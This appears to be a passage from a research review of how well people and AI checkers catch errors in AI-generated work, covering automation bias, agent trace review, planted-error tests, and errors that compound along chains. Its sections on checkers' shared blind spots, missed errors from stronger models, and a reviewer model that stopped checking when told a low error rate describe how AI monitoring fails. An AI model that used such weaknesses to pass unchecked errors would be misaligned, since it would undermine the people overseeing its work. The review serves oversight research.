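Studies of AI output show that people can miss most errors even when errors are common. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct each one adequately. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts and only one fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a survey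 afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The study had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it can't show whether the drafts led to more errors than the physicians would have made alone.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) made such a comparison in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, using a simple alert system instead of a language model. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients, with one dangerous drug on each patient's list. They told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

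| Alerts | Dangerous drug missed | Safe drug wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong (silent on the dangerous drug, warned about a safe one) | 78% | 64% |

Students did much worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts, even though the reference was always available. This is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's signal instead of checking for themselves. Interruptions and more complex cases made no difference to the bias, so it doesn't seem to require the multitasking that mattered in the flight simulator. Still, if students behaved the same way at other error rates, they would on average miss fewer dangerous drugs with the system than without it, as long as it failed on fewer than about 59% of patients.

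Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms while seeing an AI's suggested ratings. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats results of this kind as preliminary because they come from single studies or weaker designs. The randomised evidence on mammography is much more favourable. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and had 44% less screen-reading work. Rates of cancers that surfaced between screenings were no worse. Some of the AI's output was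 certainly wrong, and readers probably accepted some of those errors, but the gains outweighed the losses. The trial measured how well AI helps people find rare cancers, which is a different task from finding an AI's rare mistakes.

### Reviewing what an agent did

An agent that works for several minutes on the web leaves a trace, a log of its steps and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

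In the first study, participants used an agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it.

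The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished trace. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays, but the participants' explanations help explain the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when the agent misreads a price.

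The third study used traces from GPT-5 to test a new display built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one.

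Average confidence in the wrongly accepted answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, the true increase could be close to zero. An increase is plausible, though, because readers could easily have mistaken the display's green ticks for an independent check. The display put a tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, including those the agent had not met.

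### Help that leaves the judgment to the reader

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a kind of help that avoided this problem, at least for a while. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web and gave its own verdict was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average person. The researchers therefore accepted its confident verdicts and gave people only the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on about 60% of those.

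Some participants saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages, not its verdict. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Participants who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. For the research desk, this favours a tool that shows the relevant line of the filing over one that labels the figure correct.

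As the participants gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences. Showing participants the verdict, reasoning and confidence now made them less accurate overall.

The best combination of AI and people was right on 91.3% of the sentences. By the published figures, the AI fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that nobody reviewed because the AI was confident enough. These make up about three quarters of the errors that remained. Sending people the doubtful cases is a sensible use of their time, but it doesn't catch the mistakes the AI makes with confidence.

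### One error in five is not rare

In all of these studies of AI output, at least a fifth of what people reviewed was wrong. The rate was 22% for the physicians' drafts, about 40% for the fact-checker's verdicts and 50% in the last agent study. None of the studies directly tests what happens when a model is wrong 1% of the time.

Such a test would require much more reviewing. The 20 physicians in Biro's study saw 80 faulty drafts in total. At an error rate of 1%, they would have had to review 8,000 drafts to see as many, or 400 each instead of 18. Researchers could instead show a few errors to many people, but then no one would have time to get used to a model that is nearly always right.

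The visual search results suggest that people would miss a larger share of errors at an error rate of 1%. People may also be more alert in an experiment than at work, because they know they are being tested. But physicians who already miss two thirds of errors can't get much worse. Even if they missed every error at 1%, far fewer faulty messages would reach patients, because the share missed would grow by only half while the error rate fell by a factor of 22. Complacency is a more serious worry for people who check well now, and these studies found few of them.

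The economic models also left open whether trust grows faster than accuracy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it doesn't. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people expected the success rate they had just seen and cared only about the money, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Trust therefore rose with accuracy, but by much less than accuracy justified.

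This was a short experiment with unfamiliar software, and bids reflect the effort of writing a prompt as well as trust. It also measured whether people would use the tool, which doesn't show whether they would check its work. Much of the research has this gap. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI, while few measured whether they checked it.

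Their review does offer some guidance on prompting people to check. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, and in one study it improved error checking in three kinds of task. This supports the argument that people can oversee predictable failures more easily than random ones.

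### What people learn from checking

People can also learn from checking. In *Verification Learning Theory* (October 2026), Trattner proposed that people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know to be fallible. Learning here means what people can still do months later without the assistant. Trattner calls this the "accuracy paradox", a name Li, Yi and Chen had already used for false certainty and weaker checks. The proposal rests on theory and computer simulations, and no experiment has tested it yet.

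The theory covers people who see an assistant's verdict while judging whether evidence supports a claim, then read a correct explanation from another source. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only trial studied trained athletes. The right verdict is that the evidence is insufficient. Someone who trusts the assistant can copy that verdict without reading about the trial, while someone who doubts it is more likely to ask who took part, and so practise a rule that applies to many other claims.

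Trattner assumes that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it, and that reading an explanation without checking first teaches very little. Two predictions follow:

- People who believe the assistant is fallible should judge better later on, even if they never saw it make a mistake.
- That advantage should disappear if the task forces everyone to check. For example, the task could ask which change to the trial would alter the verdict, because the verdict itself doesn't contain the answer.

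Warnings should also wear off, because in the model people combine the error rate they were told with the verdicts they have seen. Someone who is told that the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, and gives this as much weight as 20 observed verdicts, would put the error rate at about 3% after seeing 100 correct verdicts in a row.

*The Institutional Window* describes a similar loss of skill, but in its account people learn from the AI's failures, so they would learn nothing from a flawless system. In Trattner's theory, people who really check the output can learn as much when it is correct as when it is wrong.

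Related studies make the idea plausible. Trattner cites a randomised study in which high school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. After AI became routine in colonoscopy, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%, according to Sánchez, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents will erode the skills that supervision requires, but it presents no new data.

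The weakest assumption in Trattner's theory is that people learn little from explanations alone. Beginners learn well from worked examples, especially when they explain the steps to themselves. If they learn nearly as much from reading explanations as from checking, the predicted paradox would be smaller. The remedy would still be useful, because analysts who are asked to record the page of the filing where each figure appears have to open the filing, however much they trust the model.

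## Experiments on how well AI systems catch errors

A program can check every figure in a thousand briefs against the filings without fatigue. If AI checkers find most errors, it matters less that people miss a larger share of rare ones. AI checkers have scored very high in some recent tests, mostly on errors that researchers planted.

### Planted flaws in research papers

The strongest result comes from *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, an October 2026 preprint by a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. It builds on a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers assessed three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained planted flaws, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found about 27% of the flaws. Rust's team gave the same task to 15 language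 models, none of them specially trained to review medical papers. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the flaws, and the weakest model found more than half.

The models could have remembered the old papers from their training data. To test this, the team put the same kinds of flaw into 58 trial papers from 2026 and gave the models no internet access. Most of these papers came out after the models' training had ended. The best score was 99%, so memory doesn't explain the result.

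The comparison with people is less fair. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every flaw, so many may have stopped when they found one serious enough to reject the paper. The models also benefited from reporting standards that were not yet in common use in 2008. Journals usually use more than one reviewer, and three who each found a random 27% of the flaws would find 61% between them, although real reviewers' findings probably overlap more. According to Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report from the Russian science site N + 1, two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key. They graded blind, but both come from Anthropic, as does the top-scoring model, so some bias is possible. These points probably narrow the gap a good deal without closing it.

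AI checkers were much worse until recently. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers with 91 real errors, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured the change since then on economics papers that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30% of errors in early 2025, about 83% in February 2026 and 99% in July 2026. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. The 99% applies to papers with one error each, and detection fell when a paper contained several. Since a model's errors tend to cluster, a checker may do worst on the documents that most need checking. The checkers' stated confidence was too unreliable to show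 which papers a person should still read.

### One hundred errors and eleven reviewers

Experimenters who plant errors also choose how hard they are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, but the first set was so basic that it didn't reveal differences between the models. The final set was subtler and included deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

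Litvak then ran the papers through nine versions of general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and through two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the 11 systems caught 93. Litvak also cites a study in which Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The best set-up in that study found 71.6% of the errors.

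These scores are well below 96% or 99%. The models were slightly older, from the first half of 2026, but the choice of errors probably matters more. A catch rate depends on the errors as much as on the checker, so a desk can't assume that a checker that scored 96% on trial papers will find 96% of the wrong figures in its briefs. Litvak's numbers are approximate, because an AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error and Litvak checked only a sample by hand.

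### Missing information

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the study's preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had measured other things and left them out, but no system flagged that possibility.

Omissions are a serious problem in medicine, where AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. Three published audits attribute between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes to missing information. The usual automated check is an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges detect missing facts.

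The researchers couldn't use doctors' own notes as the answer key, because all 98 they examined differed from the transcript in some important way. They had AI models extract the facts from each transcript, used those facts to repair the note, and then made flawed copies, each with a single change. In the main test, 293 copies left out a fact and 202 added or altered one. Removing a fact was surprisingly difficult because notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

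Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy of a note a lower score than the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When judges saw only one note, as they would in real use, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones.

They tried five kinds of remedy:

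- rewording the instructions
- changing the criteria
- changing the format of the answer
- taking a vote over several judgments
- having a program search for a better prompt

These changed how willing the judges were to flag notes in general, but didn't make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Psychologists who study human searchers would call this a shift in criterion with little change in sensitivity.

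Fox and colleagues suspected that the question "is anything missing?" fails because it gives a model no text to examine. They got better results when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt with both steps caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A pipeline with a separate check for each fact caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, and its flags included the missing fact. Both methods failed when the note mentioned the fact elsewhere, for example when a doctor's conclusion relied on an examination result that was missing from the examination section.

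Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This weakness therefore seems to be specific to machine judges, and people may be a useful complement in checking for omissions.

Omissions are much easier to find with the right list of what a document should contain. Trial papers follow strict rules about what to report, which probably contributed to the high scores in Rust's test. A list isn't always enough, though. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) gave models a standard checklist for trial reports, and they recognised items that a paper had reported well but didn't reliably detect missing or faulty ones. On the research desk, a brief must have nine figures, so a simple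 script can detect a missing one. Omissions from a contract summary are harder to detect because nobody knows in advance how many unusual clauses it should mention.

### Errors from stronger models

Planted errors are the same whichever model is under test, so they can't show whether better models make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this by varying the model that made the errors. GPT-4o and 14 open models of different sizes each solved problems and checked solutions. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with known answers. A checker read a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning and then judged the solution correct or incorrect. To keep the difficulty equal, Zhou and colleagues compared error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once in the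 solutions they sampled.

Errors from weak models were much easier to detect than those from strong models. On the mathematics problems, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every checker showed the same trend in all three subjects. Solutions by weak models often contained contradictions, which made their errors easier to spot. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the whole solution looked sound.

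In this example, the checker misses 32% of the weaker model's errors and 83% of the stronger model's. The stronger model therefore leaves fewer undetected errors only if it makes less than about 39% as many errors as the weaker one. Part of the rise in missed errors could come from misconceptions the stronger model shares with the checker, rather than from its greater strength, since both belong to the Qwen family.

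In a comparison of two Gemma models on fairly easy mathematics problems, the larger model was ahead by 10.3 percentage points. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted as correct, the larger model led by only 2.5 points, so checking had removed about three quarters of its advantage.

A team that buys a better model for drafting would probably use a better one for checking too. In general, models that solved more problems were also better checkers. But when a strong model had written the solutions, GPT-4o improved the results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

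All these models are old, and the planted-error tests of 2026 can't confirm or refute the pattern for current ones because they didn't vary the model that made the errors. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found fit this pattern, since they persisted in larger models and were harder to detect. The jump from 30% to 99% on economics papers shows that checkers can improve very quickly, but it doesn't show how well they would catch the mistakes of equally improved writers.

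### Blind spots that checkers share

Litvak's 11 systems caught 93 errors together, while the best single system caught 71, so using several checkers is an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on whether the checkers miss the same errors.

Suppose each checker catches 90% of errors. If two checkers miss errors independently, the probability that both miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose every checker misses the same 5% of errors but still catches 90% overall. Each must then catch about 94.7% of the remaining errors and miss about 5.3%. If those other misses are independent, the share of all errors that n checkers all miss is about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^n.

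| Checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

The second checker catches nearly half of the errors the first one missed, and further checkers catch almost no more. The share of errors missed stays above 5% however many checkers the desk adds.

The same thing happens in a verifier cascade, where each checker sees only what the previous one passed. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker passes 100, of which 50 are in a blind spot that all the checkers share. The second catches 47 of those 100, and the third catches two or three of the remaining 53. Each checker would catch 90% of the original errors if tested alone, but the later ones appear to get worse because the easy errors have already been removed. Multiplying the three miss rates from those separate tests would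 predict that one error in 1,000 survives, but about 50 do.

One way to measure correlated errors is to compare how often two checkers miss the same error with how often they would by chance. If each checker has a miss rate of m, both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m) of the errors, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 when they miss errors independently and 1 when they always miss the same ones. In the example with a shared blind spot, ρ is about 0.47.

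Another measure for models that answer questions is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time, so only agreement above that level suggests a shared cause. This matters for checking because Zhou and colleagues observed that checkers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking, so a checker that makes the same mistake as the writer will approve it.

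Litvak's results allow a rough test of whether the 11 systems missed errors independently. If they did, the chance of all of them missing a given error would be the product of their miss rates, or about 1 in 6,500. In fact, all 11 missed the same seven of the 100 errors. Some of the systems are versions of the same model, but this doesn't explain the difference. With just one system from each of the five developers, all five would still be expected to miss only two of the 100 errors if their misses were independent, but they missed at least seven.

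Extra checkers can still help, but they have to be different systems. GPT-5.5 missed 29 errors, and the other systems caught 22 of them. When Litvak ran the general models three times on the same papers, the repeats found nothing new. The commercial tool Refine.ink caught only 57 errors, but it caught more of the ones GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. It charges about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

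Checking by a different method can reduce a blind spot further. A script that compares each figure with the companies' published data doesn't share a language model's misconceptions, and neither does a proof checker in mathematics. But the desk can't measure the blind spot by how often its AI checkers agree, because they agree on correct briefs and also on wrong ones whose errors none of them can detect. Wang's theorem about auditing without labels implies that someone has to check some of the approved briefs by hand.

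### False alarms

A checker can also flag correct work. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct briefs that it flags, and the share of flagged briefs that are really wrong is qd / (qd + (1 − q)f). Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong briefs and flags 5% of correct ones. In 1,000 briefs, it would produce these results:

| Error rate (q) | Wrong briefs flagged | Correct briefs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
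|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The checker is equally good in every row, and its flags become less reliable only because there are fewer errors to find. For half its flags to be right at an error rate of 0.1%, it could flag at most about 0.09% of correct briefs.

Published false-alarm rates are much higher than that. In the clinical trial test, the models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases without planted errors. Some of those flaws may be real, because the most common complaint was that a paper's conclusions went beyond its results, which can be true of papers in leading journals. The single prompt that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes had a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. About 72% of its flags would be right if 30% of notes lacked an important fact, but only about 6% would be right if 1% of notes did.

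Whether this matters depends on how long it takes to resolve a flag. At an error rate of 1%, the checker in the table flags about 59 briefs. If each flag shows which figure is suspicious, an analyst can look up all 59 figures in about three hours, at three minutes each. That catches nine wrong briefs, saving 90 hours at ten hours each. The analyst may also be more alert, because 15% of the flagged briefs are wrong, compared with 1% of all briefs. If the flags don't show the figure, the analyst has to make all nine comparisons for each flagged brief, which takes about 26 hours and is still worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, making all the comparisons takes about 23 hours and saves nine hours.

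False alarms waste far more time when only an expert can dismiss them. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The audit covered about 50,000 papers, but most got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism, and the 872 errors came from a closer look at 659. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argues that many of the reported errors are the AI's own. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey examined a few that concerned papers he knew. The first on the list challenged a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations, but Torrey considered the claim generous but supported by evidence. A few cases can't give a false-alarm rate for the whole list, but they show that dismissing one accusation can take a specialist's time, while a model can produce hundreds with little effort.

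Adding checkers increases the number of false alarms if one flag is enough to send a brief to an analyst. If five checkers each independently flag 5% of correct briefs, together they flag 23% of them, and all five still miss the 5% of errors in their shared blind spot. Litvak's systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, an average of 364 per paper. Litvak didn't measure how many comments were mistaken, and the original papers presumably had some real faults, but an author would need a lot of time to read 364 comments.

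A desk can instead use a second checker to confirm the first one's flags. With the shared blind spot from the earlier example, both checkers would flag about 85% of the wrong briefs. If their false alarms are independent, both would flag only 0.25% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 briefs with an error rate of 1%, both would flag eight or nine wrong briefs and two or three correct ones. The analyst would have much less to read and would miss only about one more wrong brief every two years. But if both models misread the filings in the same way, the second will confirm some of the first one's false alarms.

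### What the reviewer believes about the draft

A capable AI reviewer still misses errors if it doesn't look for them. Lijo gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts of the brief, which contains nine figures, along with a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time, so the number of lookups measured how much the model checked. Its instructions set the same trade-off as the earlier example of nine three-minute comparisons, in which a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong.

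The model followed this arithmetic closely when Lijo told it the true error rate. At 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it checked every figure in every review.

Lijo then used 40 drafts, 12 of which (30%) contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure, so d fell from 1 to 0.25. Based on the times given in the instructions, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later losses.

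The reviewer was no worse at recognising an error when it looked at the right line. In every version of this test, it corrected the wrong figure whenever a lookup exposed it. Its decision not to look was reasonable, because a full check would have wasted time at a true error rate of 3%. People become complacent after long experience with a reliable machine, but a single number in the instructions was enough to make the reviewer complacent. A desk could easily cause the same problem by copying an error rate from a model's launch announcement into its reviewer's prompt.

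Warning the reviewer didn't solve the problem. Lijo repeated the test, telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong. Lijo cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which detection recovered when misleading background information was removed, but not when the reviewer was warned about it. When Lijo's reviewer had no information about the drafter, it checked every line of all 20 drafts. Leaving the error rate out of the prompt is therefore probably safer than including one that nobody has measured on the desk's own briefs.

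This was a small experiment with one reviewer model and planted errors. It also provides little evidence about how many errors go undetected at low error rates, because the 2% group had no wrong drafts and the 5% group had only one.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote those 20 drafts, and the reviewer found nothing to correct when it checked them in full. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method let an error through.

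## Experiments on errors passed along chains, teams and datasets

Each brief so far has had one reader, but people and other models often reuse a model's output. An analyst may copy the margin into a valuation, a second agent may build on the first one's work, or a developer may train a new model on an old one's answers. Whether an error fades or spreads then depends on how often later steps correct it, copy it or add to it.

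### How long a chain can run

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability r^n, which falls to one half when n = ln(0.5)/ln(r).

| Step accuracy (r) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
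| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly. This is a strong argument for optimism, but someone who needs the whole job right 99 times in 100 can still hand over only ten steps at 99.9% accuracy.

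The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a very simple task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of seven, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. This implies an average accuracy of about 95% or less per step.

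Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To test whether earlier mistakes also mattered, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The models did worse the more errors the history contained, even very large models that were nearly perfect when the history had no errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it is one reason why errors cluster.

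Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier answers also reduced it, but telling a model to verify its own work helped only partly. Leading models now usually reason before answering, so the effect probably matters less than it did.

In a further test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in one turn while staying right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If their accuracy per step was constant, GPT-5 made a mistake about once in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about once in 1,900. A single-step test with a few hundred questions could not have distinguished them.

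### Short tasks that look perfect

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, tested three reasoning models on repetitive tasks such as reversing a list, and found that r^n, which assumes independent errors, did not fit the results well. They propose that small inaccuracies build up as a model processes more text, and that the model makes a mistake once their total crosses a threshold.

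The formula has two parameters, a noise rate η and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the chance of getting a task of length n entirely right is 1 − e^(−1/(ηn²)). The table below compares this with the chance of success when each step is 99% accurate, with η set so that both give 50% at 69 steps.

| Length of task | Constant step accuracy | Accumulating noise |
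|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 35 steps | 70% | 93% |
| 69 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 138 steps | 25% | 16% |

An auditor who tested both models on ten-step tasks would prefer the second and might find no errors in its work. But on 138-step tasks, the second model fails more often than the first. If the same is true of real work, a desk has to audit its model on tasks as long as the ones it plans to hand over.

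The evidence covers eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the tasks closely but failed completely on one. A model could do all of these tasks by writing a short program, and it is unclear whether the formula also describes a job with varied steps, such as compiling a report.

### Repairs and false repairs

Long chains produce fewer wrong documents if later steps repair earlier mistakes. Suppose each step introduces an error into a correct document with probability q and repairs a wrong document with probability g. As the chain gets longer, the share of documents that are wrong approaches q/(q + g), which is about 9% if q is 1% and g is 10%. Without repair, about half the documents would be wrong after 69 steps, and nearly all of them eventually.

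If a better model cuts q to 0.1% and repairs stay as frequent, the share of wrong documents settles at 1%. But if the remaining errors are also a tenth as likely to be repaired, the share still settles at 9%, and the only gain is that it takes ten times as long to reach that level. Repair also requires access to the source, so g is close to zero once an analyst has copied a wrong margin into a slide and nobody downstream has the filing.

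An attempted repair can damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. In some scenarios, the agent has to write a plan before acting, which shows whether it intends to act on the accusation. In others, it can pass the mistaken correction to a second agent, or the accusation can come up again much later, as the agent finishes the job.

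This makes false alarms more dangerous in an automated chain than when an analyst reviews the flags. The checker in the earlier example catches 90% of wrong briefs and flags 5% of correct ones. Suppose an agent acts on every flag, repairing all the flagged briefs that are wrong and spoiling one in five of the flagged briefs that are correct.

| Error rate before checking | Wrong before, per 1,000 | Missed | Newly spoiled | Wrong after |
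|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The same checking and repair removes four fifths of the errors from the weaker model's work but slightly increases the number in the better model's. The figure of one in five is an assumption, and a careful agent with the filing open should do much better. But as the error rate in the briefs falls, a desk has to hold whatever repairs them to a higher standard, or require it to quote the supporting line of the filing whenever it changes a figure.

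### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, has the most detailed measurement of damage along a chain. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including Python code, accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and sheet music.

The researchers used edits that a second instruction can undo, so they could score thousands of edits without writing out the right answer to each. In one case, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and a new session then merges the files back into one in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original ledger. The simulation runs ten of these round trips in a row, for 20 interactions in total, and nobody checks the document between them.

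A program written for each kind of document compares the result with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100. For a recipe, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, and every one damaged the documents. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. The average loss across all 19 was 50%. Python was the main exception, with 17 models scoring at least 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse on ordinary prose and specialised formats. Earnings statements, the test's closest match to the desk's briefs, were among the fields where they scored lower.

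These results don't follow the constant-loss formula:

| Model | Score after one round trip | Prediction for ten, at constant loss | Actual score after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

The scores measure the average share of a document that survives, not the probability that a document is free of errors. All five models did better than a constant rate of loss would predict. They probably did not repair earlier losses, because each session had only the current version to work from. More likely, some documents are much more fragile than others. If four fifths of them survived every trip intact and the rest lost 16% of what remained each time, the average score would be 96.8 after one trip and about 83 after ten.

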